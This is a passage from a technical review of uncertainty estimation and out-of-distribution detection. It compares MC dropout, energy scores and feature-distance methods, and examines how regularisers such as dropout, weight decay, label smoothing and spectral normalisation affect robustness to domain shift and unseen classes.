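| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 0.547 | 0.528 | 0.625 |
| Distance to class centres | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.463 |
| Density in feature space | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |

MC dropout was significantly better than every other method across the datasets, and by a large margin on actual movements. These results make it hard to dismiss the method for unseen classes in general, but a median AUROC of 0.60 is too low for a safety alarm.

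Detection is difficult partly because brain signals are so noisy that the network can be more uncertain about a familiar movement than an unfamiliar one. Detection was better where the network classified the known movements well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for MC dropout on the largest dataset. Mulder and colleagues infer that detection will improve as classification does. This seems plausible, although differences between people could produce the correlation even if better training didn't improve detection.

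Detection also depends on which class is held out. In the largest dataset, resting and moving both hands were easier to detect than moving either hand alone. A benchmark that held out only the two easier classes would make every method look better.

Weak classification was also a problem in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026). Networks trained on three seizure types classified only 55% to 74% of recordings of those types correctly, depending on which type was held out. For detecting recordings of unknown types, the top softmax probability gave an AUROC of 0.551. An energy score did better, at 0.642.

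Energy is −log Σ exp(z_k), where z_k is the score for class k before the softmax. Unlike the softmax, it depends on the overall size of the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.41, and adding 100 to each changes the energy to −102.41 but leaves the softmax the same. If unfamiliar inputs produce smaller scores, energy can detect them where softmax cannot. On the movement datasets, however, energy did about as well as softmax.

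### Radio signals

Radio transmitters encode information by varying a wave in different ways, called modulations, and a receiver may pick up one that its classifier was not trained on. Akram, Graham and Vikalo (2026), in *PRISM-AMC*, trained networks on 10 of 11 modulations, leaving out each in turn, and used mutual information over 50 passes to detect the missing one. The average AUROC was 0.696, but it was above 0.9 for four modulations and between 0.48 and 0.54 for five.

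The average mutual information for individual classes helps explain the failures. WBFM and GFSK are both forms of frequency modulation, and even a network trained on all 11 classes correctly classified only 63% of WBFM and 57% of GFSK signals.

| Modulation left out | Average mutual information: left-out class | Average mutual information: WBFM | Average mutual information: GFSK | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
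| BPSK | 0.380 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.971 |
| QAM64 | 0.197 | 0.092 | 0.086 | 0.916 |
| QAM16 | 0.030 | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.484 |
| WBFM | 0.038 | 0.038 (left out) | 0.030 | 0.491 |
| GFSK | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.044 (left out) | 0.508 |

When BPSK was left out of training, predictions for it varied across dropout masks far more than predictions for any known class. But predictions for QAM16, when it was left out, varied less than those for WBFM or GFSK, both of which had thousands of training examples. An alarm based on mutual information would therefore flag many signals from known classes before most QAM16 signals.

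Leaving out WBFM cut the mutual information for GFSK from about 0.09 to 0.03, and leaving out GFSK had the same effect on WBFM. Much of the apparent epistemic uncertainty about these classes was evidently confusion between the two. Mutual information had risen because close predictions shifted between the two classes from one dropout mask to another, even though both classes had plenty of training examples.

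Two similar classes may not be equally easy to detect when left out of training. The network detected QAM64 well when it was left out but not QAM16, although the two are closely related modulations, with 64 and 16 possible signal states. This may be because training on QAM64 produces features that also fit QAM16, but not the reverse. Akram and colleagues suggest adding a score for the distance between a signal's features and those of the known classes. They tested only MC dropout, so their results cannot show whether the 50 passes improved on a single pass.

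### House numbers and letters

Unrelated datasets should be easier to detect than held-out classes, and they often are, as when Valdenegro-Toro tested a digit classifier on pictures of clothing. But a dataset with different labels can still share many features with the training data, which can make it harder to detect.

The letters in Not-MNIST contain the same strokes and loops as digits, so an I can resemble a 1 and a B an 8. In Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 tests, most methods gave very confident predictions on these letters, even when methods such as MC dropout used 300 samples. Variational inference with a Gaussian distribution over each weight gave the most uncertain predictions, as it had on rotated digits.

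They also tested networks trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which include animals and vehicles, on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of all the methods. The deep ensemble also had high entropy, while last-layer dropout did worse than the plain network.

Temperature scaling can raise entropy on familiar images too, so high entropy on house numbers does not make it the best detector. With two classes, it never changes how the images rank by entropy, so the AUROC stays the same. With ten classes, the ranking can change, but judging the detector still requires comparing entropy on familiar and unfamiliar images.

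These experiments also show why success on one unrelated dataset is weak evidence of success on another. Letters may activate many more digit features than clothing does. A hospital that tests its chest X-ray network on photographs of cats will learn very little about how the network responds to tumours.

### New topics and new styles

The best detector also depends on whether the classes or only the inputs have changed. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared a classifier's top softmax probability with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. The classifier was RoBERTa and the language model was GPT-2, both fine-tuned on the familiar text. Both models are very small by current standards, but the reason the two scores differ does not depend on model size.

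Suppose a text has features s that help determine its label, such as "beautifully" in a film review, and background features b that do not, such as the word "film" itself. If b is independent of both s and the label, then

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) p(b) p(y)

The background factor p(b) is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized, and an ideal classifier's output does not depend on the background. A language model's perplexity does, because the model estimates p(x) = p(s) p(b), which includes both factors.

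The AUROCs below show the difference:

| Familiar text | New text | What changed | Classifier confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five topics | News, 36 other topics | Classes | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Wikipedia, four categories | Wikipedia, ten other categories | Classes | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| Short film reviews | Longer film reviews | Style | 0.662 | 0.979 |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Domain | 0.575 | 0.987 |

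Classifier confidence detected new topics better than perplexity did, but perplexity was better in 11 of 12 comparisons where the style or domain changed. Perplexity probably did worse on new topics because much of a text's wording has little to do with its topic, so news about an unseen topic is still written like other news.

The business reviews show why a detector's low AUROC can be reasonable. The classifier classified them as positive or negative with 94.4% accuracy, slightly better than its 93.8% on film reviews, so if well calibrated, it should be confident about them. A low AUROC would be a problem only for someone who wanted to detect a change in the source of the reviews.

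Arora and colleagues did not include MC dropout in these comparisons, but the same reasoning should apply to it. In their simulated data, the ideal classifier gives every background feature a weight of zero, so changing the background would not make the dropout passes disagree, as with the grey corners of MNIST images. Real networks do not ignore the background so completely, which may be why classifier confidence usually did somewhat better than chance on new styles.

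Neither classifier confidence nor perplexity was reliable on datasets designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Classifiers were confident in the wrong label when a misleading cue pointed to it, and repetition lowered the perplexity of strange text. A hospital that expects both new diseases and new scanners would do better to check for each separately.

### Distance in feature space

Another approach measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, instead of using the predicted probabilities. The nearest-neighbour method in the brain-signal study measures the distance to the kth closest training example. DUQ measures the distance to each class's centre, while DDU fits a Gaussian distribution to each class and flags inputs in regions of low density. All three need only one pass through the network.

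Distance can keep information that the softmax loses. Suppose a network computes an input's distances to three class centres and applies a softmax to the negative distances. An input at distances 1, 6 and 6 gives the nearest class a probability of 0.987. An input at distances 10, 15 and 15 gives the same probability, but it is ten times as far from the nearest centre.

Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained this kind of network to classify galaxies into nine shapes, such as round and ringed, then tested it on about 52,000 images of familiar shapes and 15,000 of other kinds, including merging and irregular galaxies. An ordinary softmax network gave the two groups broadly overlapping entropies. With IsoMaxPlus, a training loss based on distances to learned class centres, unfamiliar galaxies had higher entropy and lay farther from the centres than familiar ones.

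This separation remained after adding MC dropout with 50 passes, but dropout does not appear to have caused it. ECE fell from 0.0095 for the softmax network to 0.0026 with IsoMaxPlus alone, and was 0.0033 with IsoMaxPlus and dropout together, although Prakash and colleagues write that dropout further improved calibration. Accuracy was the same with or without the extra passes. They did not test MC dropout on an ordinary softmax network, so its own contribution remains unclear.

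Feature-based scores have performed poorly on other datasets. On the brain signals, all three did worse than MC dropout on every dataset, and those based on class centres or density were often no better than guessing. Mulder and colleagues think that noisy signals and wrong labels make it hard to model the familiar classes. They had adapted DUQ and DDU to share one trained network, but the original versions were not significantly better at detecting unfamiliar movements. A density score was also uncompetitive on UIMNET, and Belghazi and Lopez-Paz attribute this to the large number of known classes (266).

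The tumour example suggests a more basic limit. If training discards the features that separate tumours from pneumonia, the tumour will lie near the centre of the pneumonia class, and its distance will be small. Changing the training can help by organising the features differently. IsoMaxPlus does this, and so does centre loss, which pulls each class's examples together, but tighter classes help only if the new disease falls outside all of them.

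### Are these detectors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that improving the uncertainty estimate cannot solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier of cats and dogs learns what separates cats from dogs. If an aeroplane has a feature that strongly favours one of them, the classifier can be confident even though the aeroplane looks like neither. The classifier may also be highly uncertain about a blurred photograph of a dog, which belongs to a known class.

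On this view, uncertainty scores measure how hard it is to choose between known labels, and feature-based scores measure whether an input has unusual features. Neither directly measures whether the input's class was absent from training, and larger models or better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not remove this mismatch. The radio results fit this argument well, because the network was more uncertain about two known modulations that are easily confused than about an unseen one.

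The argument is a convincing warning against treating low uncertainty as proof that an input is familiar, but a weaker reason to discard the scores. A department that rereads uncertain scans wants to find wrong answers, whatever their cause. In Band and colleagues' American eye scans, the more uncertain half contained most of MC dropout's errors. If the same threshold also flags a third of the scans showing a new disease, that is a useful addition to a check the department already needs.

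Only about 6% of the scans flagged by the alarm in the ImageNet example would show the new disease, but rereading the others could still be useful because many might be unclear or misclassified. The 64 missed scans are the more serious problem. Finding them requires information that the classifier may not have, which could come from a separate model of normal inputs, regular review of randomly chosen confident predictions, or a doctor who notices that several recent pneumonia patients have not responded to treatment.

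## Why regularisation helps with some shifts and not others

MC dropout recognised severe eye disease that was absent from its training set, yet a network can classify a tumour as pneumonia under every dropout mask. Both results depend on which features the network learned to use, and regularisation affects this in two ways. It can spread a prediction over several features, so the prediction suffers less if a blurry scanner obscures one of them. It can also shrink the weights on features that don't help separate the known classes, although a new disease may differ from those classes only in these features.

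### Two uses of dropout

During training, dropout changes the weights that a network learns. At test time, it leaves the weights alone and produces the spread. Comparing MC dropout with a plain network changes both at once, so the result cannot show which one mattered. Four versions of the same network can separate them:

| | Dropout off at test time | Dropout on at test time |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without dropout** | Plain network | Sampling alone |
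| **Trained with dropout** | Regularisation alone | MC dropout |

The two networks in the left column differ only in their training, so comparing them isolates the effect of regularisation. Comparing the two in the bottom row isolates the effect of sampling, because they have the same weights. Sampling from a network trained without dropout has little practical use, but it would show whether the spread is informative only after dropout training. A fair test would use several random seeds, keep the same uncertainty score throughout, and fix every setting before measuring anything under shift.

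Experiments provide results for part of this table. On the Lausanne brain scans, training with dropout accounted for only about 8% of the improvement in error detection. Sampling and the different uncertainty score used with it accounted for the rest. For the eye-scan network that Shrikumar and colleagues tested under label shift, averaging passes barely changed the grades, so any improvement in the grades from dropout must have come from training.

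Djupskås and colleagues compared networks trained with and without dropout, but their comparison cannot separate the two uses because they pooled predictions from several random seeds. Changing the seed alone could raise the mean squared error from 0.14 to 0.33.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared last-layer MC dropout (d = 0.5, 20 passes) with a plain network on CIFAR-10. MC dropout detected unfamiliar images slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.873 against 0.867, but it was also 93.0% accurate against 87.1%. A single dropout layer seldom makes that much difference to accuracy, so the plain network was probably undertrained. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about dropout, either as a regulariser or as an uncertainty estimate.

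### Dropout as a penalty on weights

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out what dropout training does to logistic regression, which is in effect a network without hidden layers. The model adds up features x_j with weights w_j to get a score s, and gives pneumonia a probability of p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). If y is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, the training loss is

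ln(1 + exp(s)) − ys

Dropout on the features, with the usual rescaling, leaves the average score unchanged, so it also leaves the average of ys unchanged. But ln(1 + exp(s)) curves upwards, so random variation in s raises its average. The increase is approximately half the curvature, which is p(1 − p), times the variance of s across masks. Dropout training therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty of about

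½ × d/(1 − d) × Σ_n p_n(1 − p_n) Σ_j x_nj² w_j²

where n runs over the training examples. The penalty does not depend on the labels. Apart from the factor p(1 − p), it contains the same variance that MC dropout measures at test time, so training holds down the spread on the training examples, as it does in regression, but especially on those where the model is undecided.

Suppose two features both equal 1 on a scan of pneumonia, and the model must give the scan a score of 2. It could put a weight of 2 on one feature, which makes the sum of squared weights 4, or a weight of 1 on each, which makes it 2. With d = 0.5, the exact dropout penalties are 0.23 and 0.11 respectively, so dropout favours using both features.

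Suppose a new scanner erases one of the features. If the model relied on that feature alone, its predicted probability of pneumonia falls from 0.88 to 0.50. If it used both features, the probability falls only to 0.73. This smaller drop is the main reason to expect dropout training to help when a shift damages some features and leaves others intact.

Weight decay also favours the even split, because it penalises the same sum of squares. Unlike weight decay, dropout doesn't penalise a feature on examples where it is zero, so a rarely active feature can have a large weight with little penalty. Wager and colleagues tested this with simulated data. Fifty features carried all the useful information, but each was active only 4% of the time, while 1,000 useless features were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout was 73% accurate on test cases with an active useful feature, and weight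 decay was 66% accurate.

The same light penalty could be harmful after a domain shift. Suppose a portable scanner leaves a faint mark on 4% of the training scans, nearly all of them from patients with pneumonia. The other 96% add nothing to the penalty on the mark's weight, so the model can rely on it heavily. The model would then make many false diagnoses of pneumonia at a new hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone.

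### When dropout favours a single feature

The formula above is an approximation, and it fails for large weights. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, studied the exact penalty and found that it can favour putting a very large weight on one feature. If a model uses a single feature, a share d of the dropout masks remove it. Under those masks the model gives each of the two labels probability 1/2, so the loss is ln 2. The penalty on each example therefore never exceeds d ln 2, however large the weight.

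With several features, the penalty can grow without limit if their contributions conflict. In an earlier example, two units contributed +10 and −9 to a score. With d = 0.5, the exact penalty is about 4.4, compared with 0.05 if each unit contributes 0.5. Dropout therefore spreads a prediction over features that agree. If two useful features often push the score in opposite directions, dropout may favour relying on one of them, which leaves the model unprotected if a new scanner damages that feature.

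These results apply most directly to the final layer of a network. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) reports that with hidden layers, the dropout penalty can be negative, depends on the labels and often does not rise steadily with the dropout rate. Wager and colleagues' formula therefore does not prove that dropout protects a deep network by making it use many features, though this is plausible.

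### Pixels that are always black

Weight decay provides some of the protection that people might credit to dropout. It shrinks the weights attached to the black corner pixels of MNIST images to zero, while sampling from the exact posterior leaves them random. Dropout alone would leave these weights at their random starting values, because a pixel that is always zero adds nothing to the dropout penalty.

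If the prediction loss doesn't depend on a weight, weight decay of strength λ multiplies that weight by 1 − 2ηλ at every training step, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the weight halves about every 6,900 steps and eventually gets close to zero.

Izmailov and colleagues used a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 for their MNIST networks. If noise raises 100 of the black pixels to 0.5, each hidden unit in a sampled network receives an unwanted contribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5. If weight decay has removed the weights on those pixels, the unit receives nothing from them. In one of their tests, Gaussian noise reduced accuracy from 98.5% to 70.6% for an ordinarily trained network and from 98.2% to 43.2% for networks sampled from the posterior.

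Networks trained without any weight decay were still fairly robust, because training normally starts from small weights, which stay small if nothing changes them. Larger starting weights made the networks less robust to most kinds of corruption.

The problem also arises when features vary together. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, only the sum of their weights affects the training predictions, so weights of 1 and 1 give the same predictions as weights of 3 and −1. But if noise changes the pixels from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, the equal weights still give a score of 2, while the unequal weights give 4. Weight decay favours the equal weights. So does dropout on the input pixels, because it often removes one pixel and keeps the other. Dropout can therefore replace weight decay for duplicated pixels, but not for pixels that are always black.

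Izmailov and colleagues did not test MC dropout in these cases, but they expect it to be robust. They reason that if a change in the input does not affect the full network's output, it will not affect the output of any subset of its units. This holds if weight decay has removed the change's effect on every hidden unit. It would fail if two units responded to the change but their responses cancelled, because a dropout mask could remove only one of them.

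Weight decay offers no such protection against a misleading feature that was useful in training. In another experiment, ten pixels revealed the correct label in every training image, but not in the test images. On the test images, an ordinarily trained convolutional network was 48.6% accurate, a deep ensemble 73.0%, and networks sampled from the posterior 64.3%. So the posterior can be more robust than ordinary training when the network has learned to use the wrong feature, even though it is much less robust to noise in pixels that training never used.

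### Why robustness can hide a new disease

The same process can make the network miss a tumour. If no training scan has a sharp edge around a white patch, weight decay shrinks the outgoing weights of any feature that detects such edges. The tumour's edge then has almost no effect on the output under any dropout mask, just like a corner that noise has turned grey.

The training data alone cannot show which unused features will be noise at the next hospital and which will be signs of a new disease. Regularisation shrinks the weights on all of them, which protects the diagnosis from noise but makes a new disease harder to detect. An exact posterior would keep those weights random, so predictions from its samples might vary when a new disease appears, but they would also vary in response to harmless noise.

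Centre loss is an extra term in the training loss, equal to the squared distance between an example's features and the centre of its class. Ray tested it with a detector that combined distance from the class centres, similarity to them and predictive entropy.

| | With centre loss | Without centre loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| AUROC, 50 unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes | 0.896 | 0.908 |
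| AUROC, house numbers | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| AUROC, random noise | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average AUROC | 0.937 | 0.948 |

Centre loss made the known classes much more compact and slightly improved accuracy, but it worsened detection on all three datasets. Ray suggests that very tight classes distort the distance score's estimate of how features normally vary. Another possible explanation, based on the tumour example, is that pulling every pneumonia scan towards one point removes the differences that would have set a tumour apart.

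The evidence is weaker than Ray's title implies. He ran the version without centre loss only once. Across five seeds with centre loss, the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085, not much less than the 0.012 difference between the two versions, and the best seed reached 0.945. The detector had also trained on other house numbers and random noise, so only the CIFAR-100 classes were entirely new to it. On those classes, the difference was about three times the standard deviation between seeds, which makes that result more convincing than the average. Because the detector did not use dropout masks, the experiment does not show how centre loss affects MC dropout.

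A similar penalty had little effect on how well MC dropout ranked errors in familiar text. In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) used a penalty that pulled examples of the same class together and pushed different classes apart. They measured the errors that remained as they rejected a growing share of predictions, starting with the most uncertain, so lower scores are better. The score improved from 12.9 to 12.3 on film reviews and from 44.4 to 42.4 on judging grammar, but worsened from 14.0 to 14.2 on recognising paraphrases. All three changes were smaller than the variation between runs.

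### Lower confidence without better detection

Other regularisers act directly on confidence. Label smoothing replaces the usual targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme ones. With K labels and smoothing strength ε, the target is 1 − ε + ε/K for the correct label and ε/K for each of the others. For three labels and ε = 0.05, these are 0.967 and 0.017. The loss is then lowest when the correct label's score exceeds each of the others by about 4.1, whereas with targets of 1 and 0 a larger gap always lowers the loss. Entropy regularisation also discourages high confidence, by penalising predictions that put nearly all the probability on one label.

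Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested both penalties on eight image tasks with real shifts, such as new scanners, different staining of tissue samples and new locations. They trained 420 models. Among networks trained from scratch with no later calibration, using the two penalties together gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. Neither penalty alone was as consistent. On two photograph datasets, the combination halved ECE compared with ordinary training.

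These gains often came with worse calibration on familiar data, as one would expect from a method that lowers confidence everywhere. Suppose a network is 90% confident at both hospitals, but is 90% accurate at the old one and 75% accurate at the new one. Reducing its confidence to 80% shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy at the new hospital from 15 points to 5, but creates a 10-point gap at the old one.

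Better calibration also does not necessarily improve the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because lowering every confidence score can leave their order unchanged. In Ray's experiment, temperature scaling reduced the plain network's ECE from 0.022 to 0.015, but the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images rose only from 0.867 to 0.868.

Roschewitz and colleagues found no training penalty that was consistently better than ordinary training once networks had been corrected with temperature scaling or similar methods. Including some unrelated images of textures when fitting the correction, about a tenth as many as the familiar images, helped more. This improved calibration under shift for single networks, again often with somewhat worse results on familiar data, but it tended to worsen calibration for ensembles. They did not test MC dropout.

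### Why these penalties cannot track class frequencies

Like the forward passes, a penalty on weights or confidence contains no information about how common pneumonia is at another hospital. Four of the eight tasks in the 2025 study did include changed frequencies, but always alongside other changes, so the results do not isolate this kind of shift. (The regularised weight estimation described earlier is different, because it uses predictions on scans from the new hospital.)

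Label smoothing can even make label shift harder to correct. At the NIH, 1.2% of scans showed pneumonia. A network that perfectly matched the smoothed targets, with ε = 0.05, would give an average probability of

0.95 × 0.012 + 0.025 = 0.036

which is three times the true frequency. Smoothing mixes in an assumption that both labels are equally common. The result may look better calibrated at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of scans showed pneumonia, but only because the assumption happens to push the predictions in the right direction.

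The usual correction for new class frequencies can make the error much larger. A patient whose true probability of pneumonia is 0.1% at the NIH would have a probability of about 4% at Mount Sinai, if the appearance of each class stayed the same. The smoothed network outputs 2.6% for this patient, and the correction raises this to 53%. Recalibrating the network on labelled NIH scans before applying the correction should avoid the problem.

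### Keeping distances between inputs

Spectral normalisation takes the opposite approach to centre loss and tries to preserve differences between inputs. It limits the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Vazhentsev and colleagues explain how an earlier method, SNGP, uses this in residual networks, where each block adds a correction to its input:

h(x) = x + g(x)

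If the limit ensures that g changes by at most c times the distance between two inputs, where c is less than 1, then the block's outputs are between 1 − c and 1 + c times as far apart as its inputs. With c = 0.5, an input that starts 10 away from its nearest neighbour stays at least 5 away after one block. If the tumour's sharp edge makes its scan different from every pneumonia scan, the block cannot completely erase that difference.

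The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, and after ten such blocks the lower limit is 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth of the original distance. The guarantee also depends on the part of the block that passes x through unchanged. Without that part, dividing a weight matrix by its largest stretching factor prevents excessive stretching, but the matrix still maps to zero any direction it mapped to zero before. For language models, both SNGP and Vazhentsev and colleagues normalise only one matrix near the output, so earlier layers may already have lost the relevant difference between inputs.

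A distance score with this normalisation gave the best results on most of the text datasets in the 2022 study, sometimes beating methods that needed many passes. But those tests measured how well it found errors on familiar data, not how well it detected a shift. Preserving distance should help detect both new scanners and new diseases, but it does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A hospital that installs a scanner with brighter images might get an alarm for every scan, even if all the diagnoses are still correct.

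### Using unlabelled data from the new hospital

Wager and colleagues noticed that their dropout penalty does not need labels, so unlabelled data can also be used to estimate it. Transductive dropout uses such data more directly. In *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Chan, Alaa and colleagues (2020) trained a network on labelled patients from one country and unlabelled patients from another. The training loss is lower when the variance across masks is small for the labelled patients and large for the unlabelled ones.

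If v is the variance, the method treats v/(1 + v) as the probability that a patient comes from the new country. The added loss is

labelled patient: ln(1 + v)

unlabelled patient: ln(1 + 1/v)

With v = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.01 for a labelled patient but 4.6 for an unlabelled one. With v = 1, it is 0.69 for either. A second network chooses the dropout rate for each patient, so the spread can rise for patients unlike those in the labelled data. The network must still fit the labels, and patients who could plausibly come from either country push the variance both up and down. The penalty encourages a larger spread where labelled data are missing, which ordinary dropout training does not do.

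The test used data from 240,486 American prostate cancer patients for training and from 10,086 British patients as the new population. The British patients were older on average and had higher levels of PSA, a protein that doctors use to monitor the disease. The table gives the AUROC for predicting deaths and for predicting the model's errors on British patients from the spread.

| Method | Predicting deaths | Predicting errors |
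|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, d = 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.730 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.791 | 0.794 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.761 | 0.782 |
| Different dropout rate for each patient | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Transductive dropout | 0.861 | 0.857 |

Letting the dropout rate vary between patients produced more than half of the improvement over MC dropout in predicting errors. Adding the penalty that uses unlabelled data produced the rest. This 2020 result came from small networks and tables of patient records, so it does not show that the method would work on scans.

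When scans from two hospitals differ as obviously as those from the NIH and Mount Sinai, transductive dropout could satisfy its penalty by giving every scan from the new hospital a large variance. These large variances would correctly signal the change of hospital but would not help a doctor choose which scans to reread.

The method also assumes that patients with the same features have the same risk in both countries, so it cannot correct for label shift. It might help with a new disease if the unlabelled scans include some cases, but it could respond to the scanner just as easily as to the disease.

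### Mixup and very large dropout rates

Mixup trains a network on blends of examples. For instance, a blend of 70% of a pneumonia scan and 30% of a healthy one has targets of 0.7 for pneumonia and 0.3 for healthy. This discourages abrupt changes in confidence between the two scans. Ray cites a 2019 study by Thulasidasan and colleagues, which found that mixup improved calibration and reduced overconfidence on unfamiliar data. Chan and colleagues tested an MC dropout network with a version of MixMatch, which combines mixup with guessed labels for the unlabelled patients. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.726, no better than the 0.730 for MC dropout alone. Because MixMatch involves more than mixup, this is only indirect evidence about mixup.

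Raising the dropout rate strengthens both uses of dropout, but not equally. With the same weights, raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 triples the standard deviation of a score across masks. The approximate training penalty grows ninefold, but the exact penalty for one very large weight grows only from 0.35 to 0.62. Training and testing can use different rates, so a designer could train with a very high rate, then use a lower one for sampling at test time or switch dropout off.

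The evidence on high dropout rates is limited. Weiss and Tonella's uncertainty scores still ranked errors well at rates up to 0.7 on digits and CIFAR-10, but a rate of 0.5 harmed the brain-lesion network. Neither result shows how rates of 0.9 or more affect performance under shift.

### Regularisers and shifts compared

In this table, "measured" means a claim rests on an experiment, "argued" means it rests on reasoning about how the method works, and "unknown" means the studies above leave the question open.

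| Regulariser | Domain shift | Changed class frequencies | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in training | Measured, mostly together with sampling: often better calibration, mixed accuracy | Argued: no information about new frequencies | Measured together with sampling: mixed results |
| Weight decay or small starting weights | Measured: protects against noise in unused pixels | Argued: no information about new frequencies | Argued: may discard features that a new class needs |
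| Label smoothing with entropy regularisation | Measured: better calibration, often worse on familiar data | Argued: no information about new frequencies, and smoothing can distort the correction | Argued: lower confidence need not improve detection |
| Mixup | Measured only as part of MixMatch: no better at predicting errors | Argued: no information about new frequencies | Measured: less overconfidence on unfamiliar data |
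| Very large dropout rates | Unknown | Argued: no information about new frequencies | Unknown |
| Centre loss | Unknown | Argued: no information about new frequencies | Measured in one comparison: slightly worse detection |
| Spectral normalisation | Argued: helps detect changes, including harmless ones | Argued: no information about new frequencies | Argued: preserves differences that a new class may need |
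| Transductive dropout | Measured on patient records: better at predicting errors | Argued: assumes that the same features imply the same risk | Unknown |
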